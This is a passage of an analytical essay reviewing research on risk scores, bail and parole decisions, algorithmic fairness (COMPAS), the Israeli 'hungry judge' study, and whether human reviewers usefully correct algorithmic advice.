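*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, compares a model with bail judges in New York City. These judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and some release more people than others, although they see roughly similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and count the ten that the model rates riskiest as jailed. This leaves 80 releases, as many as the strict judge made, and the researchers know how all 80 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them caused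 trouble than the strict judge's 80, the model chose the ten additional defendants to jail better than the strict judge did.

The model did better than the judges. According to the study, the city could have used it to jail as many people as before with less crime, or fewer people with no more crime. The main outcome was failure to return to court, the risk that New York law required bail judges to consider.

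The same test is less useful for parole. Bail judges release most defendants, but many parole boards refuse most prisoners, so the usual proposal is for a board to release more people, and the outcomes of those extra releases are unknown. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, nevertheless tried to estimate what New York's board could have achieved. They trained a combination of machine-learning models on people released between 2012 and 2015 to predict arrest for any offense and for a violent felony within three years, then ranked prisoners by predicted risk. In UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023), Laqueur said that, on a conservative estimate, the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising either arrest rate, while also removing racial disparities in release.

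If a board releases more people and the arrest rate stays the same, the number of arrests rises. If it releases 200 people and police arrest 20% of them, there are 40 arrests. If it releases 400 at the same rate, there are 80. Freeing another 200 people may justify the 40 extra arrests, but a legislature should know about them. The estimate assumes that refused prisoners would have behaved much like released prisoners with similar files, which is reasonable only if the board learns little from its interviews.

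The finding also doesn't show that New York's commissioners are poor forecasters. A board that refuses an old man because release would "deprecate" a killing may agree with the model's prediction that he is harmless. Laqueur and Copus set out to measure the effects of decisions that are not based on risk, and their study can estimate how many years of prison such a policy adds while preventing almost no crime. Whether the killing justifies those years is a separate question.

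### Amateurs, COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

People with no training can apparently predict reoffending as well as a commercial risk score. In a 2018 experiment, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of defendants to people they recruited online, who guessed whether each defendant would reoffend. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) cites the experiment as showing that COMPAS, a widely used tool, predicts no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

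The participants in Dressel and Farid's experiment had an advantage over parole boards, because they learned after each guess whether it was right. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. When they withheld the feedback or supplied more information about each defendant, statistical models did better than people. These conditions are closer to those of a parole board, which gets a thick file and rarely learns how its decisions turned out. But no participant in either experiment could question a defendant, so the experiments cannot measure what an interview adds.

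COMPAS was already the subject of a dispute about race. ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true at once, as an invented example with two groups of 1,000 people shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500, of whom 300 reoffend (60%) | 250, of whom 150 reoffend (60%) |
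| Low risk | 500, of whom 100 reoffend (20%) | 750, of whom 150 reoffend (20%) |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 700 |
| Share of these classed as high risk | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

"High risk" means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, so the score passes Northpointe's test. It fails ProPublica's because someone in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated high risk as a similar person in group B. This is because 40% of group A reoffend, compared with 30% of group B. The designers could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for group A, but "high risk" would then mean a different chance of reoffending in each group. A score cannot satisfy both tests unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

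If parole board members sorted prisoners into the same categories by intuition, their false positive rates would differ in the same way, but there would be no table showing the difference. The argument also depends on the rates of 40% and 30%. If police watch group A more closely, some of the difference between those rates may reflect arrests rather than conduct.

### Rulings before and after a meal

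The best-known evidence against human judges in parole cases is an Israeli study that did not involve an algorithm. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. The judges sat on two parole boards that together handled about 40% of the country's parole requests, and a criminologist and a social worker advised each board. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two meal breaks. About 65% of rulings favoured the prisoner at the start of the day or just after a meal. That share fell steadily to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the next break.

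The pattern held when Danziger and colleagues controlled for the severity of the crime, earlier imprisonment, time served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan. Each of the eight judges was more generous early in a session than late. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then take the easier course of leaving things as they are. Favourable rulings did take longer (7.4 minutes on average against 5.2) and needed more words.

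Almost half of the "rejections" were postponements, and the board usually looked at those cases again about a month later, so the figure of nearly zero is less alarming than it sounds. About a fifth of the rulings were on requests other than parole, such as a transfer to another prison.

The conclusion depends on cases reaching the judge in an order unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues thought the order met this condition because it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and lawyers could not see how the session was going. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard got a different account when they interviewed people involved in the process, including a judge. Glöckner (2016) reports their account in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before stopping, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in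 a session. These prisoners are less likely to get parole anyway, so the success rate would fall even if the judge never got tired or hungry. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they did not say whether it was still as large.

Glöckner found another explanation that does not require the cases to be in any special order. A judge who wants to eat at about one o'clock will avoid starting a long case at five to one, and long cases tend to end well for the prisoner. In his example, with five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases would still fit into the session, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Short refusals therefore fill the last places, and longer cases open the next session. He simulated a judge who made no mistakes, heard cases in random order and planned her time this way. The time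 of a hearing never changed the ruling, but the results followed nearly the same pattern as the real ones.

The simulated judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take. She might estimate this from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges learned nothing about a case until the prisoner appeared. When Glöckner removed this foresight from the simulation, the decline in favorable rulings vanished. It returned only when he both assumed that each ruling resembled the one before and, like the original researchers, dropped the last 5% of cases in each session. He also doubts that tiredness could produce such a large effect, because a joint experiment by 23 laboratories found no significant evidence of the mental depletion that the theory relies on.

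Two of the original researchers returned to the subject with new data. In the discussion paper *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings from 2005 to 2008 on new parole requests in the same setting. They left out postponements and kept the cases at the end of each session. The success rate still fell, but only from about 60% to about 30%. They found little support for Glöckner's explanation, and the decline appeared whether or not prisoners had lawyers.

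How the cases were ordered is still in some doubt. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set the order at random, which differs from both the 2011 paper's description and what the critics heard. In the newer sample, only about 40% of prisoners had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times could hardly have determined everyone's place. A prisoner's place in the queue most likely made some difference, but a much smaller one than the famous fall to zero. Even the larger effect would be evidence of noise, not evidence that a score would choose better people to release. The moral weight of that noise is a separate matter.

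### Checking a board against its own decisions

*The Recon Approach* proposes using machine learning to analyze the parole board's decisions rather than predict prisoners' conduct. "Recon" is short for both reconnaissance (looking for patterns across thousands of hearings) and reconsideration (picking out individual refusals for a second look). Three of the four authors worked at Stanford. Their pilot concerns California, where the board schedules about 6,000 hearings a year.

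California is a good place to try this because its parole board must produce a public transcript of every hearing. Most transcripts run to 100 or 150 pages, so earlier researchers, who read them by hand, each covered about 100 to 750. Bell and colleagues obtained 35,105 through records requests and a lawsuit. They planned to train software to extract about fifty facts from each transcript, such as the date of the prisoner's last disciplinary write-up, and then to show which facts were associated with release. In 2021 they had a preliminary tool, built from 426 hand-coded transcripts, that finds the real cases most similar to a hypothetical prisoner's and shows how the board decided them.

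To find refusals to reconsider, the software would look for exceptions to the board's usual decisions. If the board released 90% of prisoners who had served over 25 years, completed more than 15 programmes and gone five years without a write-up, the tool would list the 10% it refused, and a person would read those files. Bell and colleagues stress that an unusual refusal may be justified. Refusals rarely get such attention now, because the governor's office reviews every grant of parole but only a small fraction of refusals, and the courts require only "some evidence" of danger. A refusal becomes final 120 days after the hearing, which would leave time for a check.

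Flagging exceptions and publishing the overall pattern of decisions have to go together. If the board were harsher towards black prisoners, a tool that only looked for exceptions would treat a black prisoner's refusal as normal and be less likely to flag it. Reviewers would then reverse fewer such refusals, and the tool, trained on their decisions, would flag fewer still. Publishing the overall pattern would expose the problem, and the designers could then have the tool test whether the expected decision would change if the prisoner were not black.

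Researchers disagree about how often boards treat prisoners differently by race. Juvenile Justice Information Exchange's *California Parole Hearings Weighted Against People of Color, Those Without Private Attorneys* describes a study of prisoners with at least average participation in programmes and several years of good conduct. Their chances of parole differed greatly depending on their race, who paid their lawyer and whether a victim's family objected. Bell and colleagues cite a study of 754 California hearings that found no significant effect of race. In Israel, Danziger and colleagues found no effect of ethnicity, but *Access to Justice via Parole*, which analyses 2,361 cases, reports lower odds of release for the minority group after controlling for other factors. Such disagreements are hard to resolve with small hand-coded samples, which is a good reason to want all 35,105 transcripts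 in a usable form.

Recon does not forecast anything, so it avoids the problem of selective labels, but it only compares the board's decisions with one another. It would flag Martin Doyle's refusal if his board had released most men with a record like his, but not if the board had refused nearly all of them for no good reason.

### The argument that humans are worse

Comparisons like these support what Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), call the "Awful Human Argument", that machines should decide because people decide badly. Solove and Matsumi agree that people decide badly, but argue that using a machine changes the decision itself, because a machine can use only what someone has turned into data. A score omits whatever is hard to measure and gives more influence to what is left. In sentencing, debate about whether a tool predicts reoffending accurately can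 distract from the question of how much reoffending ought to matter.

They also argue that consistency makes bias worse, because a prejudiced score affects everyone it is used on, not just the people who come before one prejudiced judge. This is true, but consistent bias is easier to find. ProPublica could test COMPAS because its scores were on record and applied one formula to thousands of people. Getting the material for a similar test of California's parole board took a lawsuit.

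Solove and Matsumi say that forecasts of reoffending cannot be verified, because the future has not happened and the decision itself alters it. This is true for one refused prisoner, and is a form of the selective labels problem. It is overstated for groups, since a state can check whether about 40 in 100 of the people it released with 8 points had a new conviction. Their argument is stronger when they say that many decisions have no correct answer to check against. For example, a court's verdict can be factually wrong, but there is no correct sentence length to compare with the one it chose.

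People who favour algorithms often assume that software will keep improving while human judgment stays as it is. Bell and colleagues answer that boards could improve too if someone showed them the patterns in their own decisions, though they admit that nobody knows by how much. Researchers have separately tested what boards do with forecasts, in Pennsylvania and elsewhere.

### Remorse, mercy and change

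The studies of bail and parole score a decision by one outcome, usually an arrest or a missed court date. Anything else a board considers counts only if it helps predict that outcome. For example, if remorseful prisoners reoffend less, a board that can recognise remorse should do better in the comparison. But a board may also think that remorseful prisoners deserve earlier release, and that reason doesn't count in a comparison based on arrests. Releasing a remorseful prisoner instead of one with a slightly lower risk would even count as an error.

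In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, an invented war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the ruling under appeal fit precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but hardly affected the model, which followed precedent. Which behaviour is better depends on whether judges should apply the law strictly or show mercy, and no measure of accuracy can settle that. Later models may behave differently.

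Judging whether someone's character has changed during a sentence is partly a matter of prediction. A model can include courses and disciplinary records, but completing a course is weak evidence of change, and five of Doyle's eight points would remain whatever he did. A good interviewer might notice what the record misses, but it is doubtful that boards do. San Quentin News' *Study finds static case factors outweigh person's transformation* reports the Prison Policy Initiative's conclusion that commissioners in the systems it studied tended to use their discretion to refuse parole rather than grant it. It also reports Wang's suggestion that members with clinical knowledge or relevant personal experience might release people more often. If boards give little weight to change, their ability to notice it is a poor argument for keeping them.

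A risk score estimates what a prisoner will do if the board releases him now. Most prisoners leave eventually, so the board also needs to know whether keeping him longer will make him more or less dangerous. Two men may have the same 40% risk, but one may be learning a trade in prison while the other loses his family and makes criminal friends. A forecast that is equally accurate for both would give the board no reason to treat them differently.

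In the sample of Israeli parole rulings that Meier and colleagues studied, 36.7% of prisoners who got early release later returned to prison, compared with 49.9% of those who served the full term. Judges presumably released the safer prisoners, so this difference alone doesn't show that early release kept people out of prison. To estimate the effect of release itself, Meier and colleagues compared prisoners heard early in a session with those heard late. This method assumes that an early place makes release more likely and is unrelated to a prisoner's character. They estimated that each percentage point added to a prisoner's chance of parole lowered his chance of returning to prison by 0.6 percentage points.

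Taken literally, this would mean that parole cut the risk of return by 60 percentage points for prisoners whose parole decision depended on their place in the queue. That is hard to believe, because only about half of those who served the full term returned at all. The method also fails if the weaker cases came last, as critics of the 2011 study maintained. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, but Meier and colleagues mention research from the US state of Georgia that found the opposite effect: each month less in prison raised the chance of return within three years by 1.3 percentage points.

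## Whether human reviewers correct algorithmic advice

A forecast that is more accurate than a parole board on past cases will improve the board's decisions only if the members can tell when to follow it. Huq suspects that human reviewers would add more errors than they removed. Susienka expects that officials who feel pressure to conform will rarely overrule a system, while the EU's AI Act is based on the assumption that trained officials can catch its mistakes. Researchers can test all three claims because they concern how people use advice. Some studies have provided a score in certain cases and withheld it in others, and some have examined the records of judges who had scores.

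### A score shown at random

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge holds a short hearing and either releases the person on a signature bond, with no money paid, or requires cash bail. The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court took place there, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a person's age and criminal record to rate the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula turns the three ratings into a single recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail. The researchers gave this recommendation to the judge in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

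Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Their counts give the following picture.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |
| Recommendation was harsher | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge was harsher | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
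| Judge required cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The judge agreed with about 70% of the recommendations without having seen them, presumably because the judge and the formula relied on many of the same facts. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by less than six percentage points. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this kind of research, reports that judges followed the score 70% of the time. The counts give 75.5%, but neither figure measures how often the score influenced the decision. So under the SCHUFA ruling, agreement in three out of four cases would not by itself show that a board "draws strongly" on a score.

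To find out whether the judge's decisions got better, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, since no one knows how a person held to cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment offers a way around this. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 people, and the judge gives signature bonds to 750 in each half. Without the score, 150 of those 750 commit a new crime and 600 do not. With the score, 140 do and 610 do not. Because people were assigned at random, both halves contain about the same number who would behave well on a signature bond, even though that number is unknown. If ten more of them got one when the judge saw the score, about ten fewer faced cash bail unnecessarily. The comparison therefore shows the change in both kinds of mistake, releasing people who commit new crimes and imposing cash bail on people who would have behaved well, but it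 doesn't show the total number who faced cash bail unnecessarily.

In the real data, neither kind of mistake changed by a statistically significant amount for any of the three outcomes. Always following the recommendation would have meant cash bail in about 36% of cases instead of 25%, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it would have produced significantly more errors on missed court dates and violent crime, particularly false positives. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. The judge did correct the tool, in that the judge's decisions were better than the tool's, but the judge did just as well without it.

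A small overall effect can hide opposite effects on different groups. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women, regardless of their risk, and stricter with men it rated as risky. It found no substantial effect on racial differences.

The trial has limits as evidence about parole. The data are interim. The main measure treats a missed crime and needless cash bail as equally bad, though a legislature might not. The judge saw the score in half the cases and may have applied lessons from it in the other half, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The trial also tested only one tool in one county. The model that Kleinberg and colleagues built for New York did better than that city's judges, at least in simulations, so a better tool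 might have given the Dane County judge advice worth following.

### Advice to people with no training

Laboratory experiments use past cases with known outcomes, so researchers can mark every answer right or wrong. Green and Chen asked lay participants to predict what defendants would do, with and without an algorithm's advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who saw the advice predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone.

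The second half of that finding implies that participants would have been more accurate if they had always followed the algorithm's advice. When a participant agrees with the algorithm, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If the algorithm is right about 68 defendants in 100 and people who have seen its advice are right about 64, their overrides introduce four more errors than they correct.

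Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, considers these experiments with others and concludes that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They discount good predictions, rely on poor ones, and may show racial bias in how they use the advice. In Green and Chen's work, advice reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. Many people hardly react to advice. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

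Green reports that explaining the algorithm to reviewers has mostly failed to help them correct its advice. In several experiments, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, in one case even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation worked better.

A score can also influence a decision even when no one defers to it. In simulated bail and sentencing cases, judges, law students and lay people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing. This is a particular worry for parole because boards must consider more than the forecast. Martin Doyle's 8 points might lead even a board member who disagrees with them to spend most of the hearing on whether Doyle will reoffend.

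Most of these participants had only the facts that the algorithm had, so they could improve on it only by reasoning better from those facts. That is hard to do when a formula weighs the same five facts consistently. A parole board can know things that the score leaves out, so the experiments are better evidence about a reviewer who reads a summary sheet than about one who has questioned the prisoner.

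### Eight, sixteen and thirty-two decisions

A parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) seems more encouraging. The researchers recruited 48 Americans online, showed them profiles of supposed parole candidates, with photographs, and asked whether they would grant or deny parole. The criminal histories came from the Florida records that ProPublica had used. The researchers paired each history with both races and both sexes, so that neither race nor sex predicted reoffending.

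Everyone worked under three conditions, in varying order: with no advice, with a recommendation said to come from an AI system, and with such a recommendation next to a chart. The chart supposedly showed how far the AI was biased against a racial group and which facts contributed to the bias. There was no AI. The recommendations were right exactly half the time by design, and a random number generator produced the charts.

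Accuracy stayed close to 60% throughout, but the average gap between a participant's accuracy on black candidates and on white ones fell from 26.6 percentage points without advice to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that displaying possible bias makes people fairer.

However, the three conditions had different numbers of decisions, which alone could produce the pattern. The gaps are absolute, so chance differences raise the average whether a participant did better on white or black candidates, and they don't cancel out. Without advice, each participant judged four candidates of each race, so a single answer could create a gap of 25 points. With the chart, there were 16 candidates of each race, and one answer was worth about 6 points. The last column of the table gives the average gap to expect from people with no racial bias who have a 60% chance of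 being right about any candidate.

| Condition | Decisions | Candidates of each race | Accuracy | Reported gap | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 4 | 60.2% | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| Advice | 16 | 8 | 59.4% | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Advice and bias chart | 32 | 16 | 59.8% | 11.1 | 13.7 |

Without advice, the reported gap is almost exactly what would be expected by chance. The gap was 5.6 points smaller with the chart, and a fall of 5.5 points would be expected by chance. The last two reported gaps are slightly below the chance figures, perhaps because some profiles were easy and others hard, so the results depended less on chance than the calculation assumes.

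The gap between men and women also fell, from 24.5 points to 17.2 and then 11.0, although the chart concerned race and nobody had told the participants that the AI might be unfair to either sex. This is easier to explain if the gaps shrank because participants made more decisions than if the chart made them watch for racial bias.

Before the study, Daish and colleagues ran a simulation on synthetic data and concluded that the variability from the different numbers of questions was not significant. They give no figures to support this conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. To settle the matter, one could draw eight decisions at random from each participant in each condition, with the same mix of candidates, and compare the gaps again.

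They also report that refusals became more accurate. Of the candidates whom participants refused, 45% had reoffended in the first condition, 53% in the second and 63% in the third. The first figure is odd because overall accuracy was 60%. Half the candidates were reoffenders, so anyone who is right about more than half of them, and refuses at least one, must be right in more than half of the refusals. Averaging percentages computed from three or four refusals per person probably distorted the figure. So the experiment does not show that the chart improved anything, though it does not rule out a small benefit.

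The study does show that participants deferred a little to the AI, even though its recommendations contained no information. Someone who ignored the recommendations would have agreed with them half the time. Participants agreed in 59% of cases, and in 57% when they also had the chart, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### What judges do with recommendations

Volunteers don't have careers to protect or crowded courtrooms to manage, so findings about them need to be checked against the records of real officials. In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score into sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of a study by Stevenson and Doleac, judges often departed from the recommendation. An offender's age, marriage and employment helped predict departures and were associated with lighter sentences. Race also predicted them,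 but black offenders got longer sentences than the recommendation implied. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the score, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. The estimate assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, but selective labels cast doubt on that assumption.

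Whether the Virginia judges were wrong to depart from the algorithm's advice depends on their aims. A judge who keeps a married man with a job out of prison may be misjudging his risk, or may think that imprisoning him would do his family undeserved harm. No comparable reason excuses treating black offenders more harshly than others with the same score.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied which bail judges improve on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. Using the random assignment of cases to judges, they found that some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended and others made worse ones. They collected details that the algorithm had not used, such as where the defendant lived, what a pretrial officer had recommended and whether there were aggravating circumstances. Adding these details to a model made its predictions of the better judges' decisions more accurate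 and its predictions of the worse judges' decisions less accurate. The better judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating features. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will cause trouble before trial.

Both groups of judges considered information beyond the score, but only one group considered information that mattered. This explanation is tentative because the study included only 62 judges. It suggests that extra information is valuable only if reviewers know which parts of it to ignore, and a state can't assume that its reviewers know this.

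Evidence on whole court systems is weaker. Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of places that had adopted risk tools. By their estimate, a court that locked up 50 of every 100 people without a tool would lock up about 39 with one, and reoffending would fall slightly. But they judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias, since places that adopt a risk tool often change other things at the same time.

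Automation bias is undue deference to software, which the AI Act warns against. It can lead to errors of omission, when someone does nothing because the system raised no alarm, or errors of commission, when someone follows a recommendation despite evidence against it. Green cites studies in which experts made both kinds of error, and in which training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system thought three times as many were correct as actually were. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, find no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and note that the score's influence in Virginia declined over the years.

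The two positions are closer than they seem, because Green also says that American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice. But he says they usually do it badly, by detaining people whom the tool would release and by treating black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Susienka's prediction that officials would rarely overrule a system is therefore wrong for judges, though it may still hold for officials with less standing. A judge has years of practice at deciding such cases alone and little to fear from overruling a score. A junior officer who checks a hundred automated refusals a day has neither advantage, and is probably more like the police officers in London. Parole board members fall somewhere between, and the Dane County result may overstate how well they would correct algorithmic advice.

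### Oversight as a licence

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasize officials' discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that these policies fail to prevent harm and also cause it, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a tool that nobody would trust to work unsupervised.

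His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments justify the use of doubtful algorithms by pointing out that a person can overrule them.
2. People are mostly unable to recognise which recommendations they should overrule.
3. The doubtful algorithms therefore do about as much harm with a human check as without one.
4. The check still quiets public criticism, and when something goes wrong it supplies an official to blame.

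He finds the pattern in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin judges responded to their own doubts about COMPAS with a written warning and upheld a sentence that the score had supposedly not changed. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so courts have no reason to use one that may only accompany sentences judges would have passed anyway. A court that did not trust COMPAS to change a sentence should not have allowed its use at sentencing.

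His examples of blame are more troubling. Detroit police arrested a black man based on a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed careless investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service called its algorithm for sorting job seekers objective and precise, then defended it from critics by saying it was only a second opinion. A parole agency could similarly advertise the accuracy of its score when it bought it, then blame the reviewer who signed a mistaken refusal.

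The second premise claims too much. The Dane County judge's decisions were better than the tool's recommendations, and some judges in the bail study improved on the algorithm. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. A safer claim is that some reviewers help, many do not, and governments rarely know which kind they have. That is enough to support his main point, because a government that has never tested its reviewers has no right to present them as a safeguard.

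He proposes institutional oversight before an agency uses an algorithm, rather than human oversight as a blanket excuse for using it. The agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision. An algorithm is harder to justify the more the decision depends on weighing conflicting aims in individual cases, and the less reliable the tool is. If people are to work with the tool, the agency would also need evidence that they do better with it than without it, first from experiments with lay people and then from experiments with the officials who would use it. The agency would publish its report, which would need approval from an elected body or through a formal public consultation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already handles surveillance technology this way, requiring city departments to report to the council before they use it.

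Parole requires a good deal of discretion, so the default under this scheme would be a human board, and the agency would have to prove that showing the board a score improved its decisions. Based on the interim results, the PSA would not have met this requirement in Dane County.

Even with institutional oversight, somebody still has to check individual records. A council can reject a score that is wrong too often, but it can't discover that the phone in Martin Doyle's cell belonged to his cellmate. Green proposes to stop relying on individual review to make a bad tool acceptable, but does not propose to abolish the review itself.

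### Keeping unfit tools out

One could go further and argue that reviewers should not correct forecasts at all. If the tool predicts better than the reviewer, overrides will on average make decisions worse, and if it does not, the state should stop using it. On this view, the state should protect people before it puts a tool into use, and telling officials to apply their own judgment to a doubtful score is worse than either following the tool or not using it.

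For some uses, a test of accuracy would be enough. A court may rely on DNA-matching software without knowing how it works if the software makes fewer mistakes than laboratory staff and spreads them fairly. Forecasts of a person's own conduct have to meet a further condition. When the state burdens someone for other people's safety, it should give him a fair chance to avoid that burden by behaving differently. So a score that keeps people in prison may count only what they have done themselves, and only if they could have known it would count. A score that uses their parents' divorce fails this condition, and a reviewer cannot fix this by giving the score less weight, because the divorce should have had no weight at all.

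The condition would put half of Doyle's 8 points in doubt. His age at the hearing is not something he did, and nobody warned him at 17 that an arrest would count for three points against him at 41. His convictions would still count, as would his disciplinary finding if it is true. But age is among the best predictors of reoffending, so decisions based on a score without it would wrongly keep more old men in prison and release more young men who are dangerous. The condition would also apply to human boards, which often consider whether a prisoner has a family to go home to.

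The first part of the argument is incomplete, because a tool can be better than a reviewer on average and still be plainly wrong about someone. Suppose Doyle had a stroke last year and can no longer walk. His score would still be 8, because none of the five items concerns his health, and even a reviewer with no general talent for forecasting would be right to disregard the score. But reviewers also see exceptions where there are none, as the judges did when they jailed people for having an out-of-state address. Whether to allow overrides therefore depends on how often reviewers are right when they believe they have found an exception, which an agency can measure.

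### More than a signature

Green found that official calls for "meaningful" review generally mean that the reviewer should be free to disagree with the tool, understand it and consider everything relevant. He is sceptical about all three requirements because judges are already free to disagree, explanations have not reliably improved decisions, and people find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it.

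A reviewer needs information that the score lacks. If she sees only Doyle's five items and their total, she can check little more than the addition. She also needs the report behind the disciplinary finding and a chance to ask Doyle and his cellmate about the phone. She should form a provisional view from this material before she learns the score, because forming a view first is one of the few measures that have improved people's use of advice in experiments.

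All this takes time. An officer who has to review 100 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which is not enough to read a disciplinary report, let alone question anyone about it. An agency that sets this pace is in practice choosing to have the officer confirm the score. None of these studies varied how long reviewers had, so the case for more time rests on common sense.

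Understanding how a tool works seems to help reviewers less than one might expect. Most risk scores are simple sums. The only parole or court system that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find using more advanced machine learning is Pennsylvania's parole board, which Richard Berk described in 2017. Its tool is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and no board member could trace a forecast through it by hand. In one experiment that Green cites, people who could see how a model worked became worse at spotting its mistakes. A simple score helps Doyle dispute his points, but it may not make the reviewer more likely to notice an error.

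Reviewers need more than a rule that permits overrides to have real authority. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. This may prevent careless departures, but it also makes agreeing with the score much less work than disagreeing with it. An agency could offset this by asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed. Blame would be harder to address because only mistaken releases come to light, so an agency that wants honest reviews has to defend reviewers whose reasonable releases turn out badly.

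Finally, the agency has to record overrides and their outcomes, because the number of overrides doesn't show whether reviewers chose the right people to release. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and a reviewer who overrode one case in ten at random would meet that expectation. If 40 in 100 people with Doyle's score normally have a new conviction within three years, but only 25 in 100 of those whom reviewers release do, the reviewers have identified safer people than the score could. If the figure is 40, they have chosen no better than they would have by chance. The agency should also compare overrides by race, given what happened in Virginia.

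Overrides that keep people in prison are harder to check, because the agency never learns what those prisoners would have done if released. It could assign files to reviewers at random and compare strict reviewers with lenient ones, as researchers have done with bail judges. It could also withhold the score in a random share of cases, as in Dane County, to find out whether the score helps. Finally, it could give each reviewer a few test files that contain a deliberate mistake, such as another prisoner's disciplinary finding, and count how many the reviewer signs.

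## Whether stated reasons match what drove the decision

An agency can test whether a reviewer notices mistakes by planting one in a file, but it is harder to find out whether the reasons she writes are the ones she acted on. Suppose a board member refuses Martin Doyle parole, writes that he lacks insight into his crime, and sincerely believes that is why she refused him. If the actual reason was that his manner irritated her, he can work on his insight for two years and get the same answer. The state owes a prisoner reasons partly so that he can dispute them or act on them, and mistaken reasons are little use for either. The case for a human explanation is therefore weaker if people often don't know why they made their decisions.

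### Four pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people often cannot say what influenced them, and reports some small experiments by the two psychologists. In one, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

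In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, but their dislike had made the accent and mannerisms seem worse. The same could easily happen at a parole interview. A board member who dislikes a prisoner may find his account of the crime unconvincing, then give the account as her reason for refusing him.

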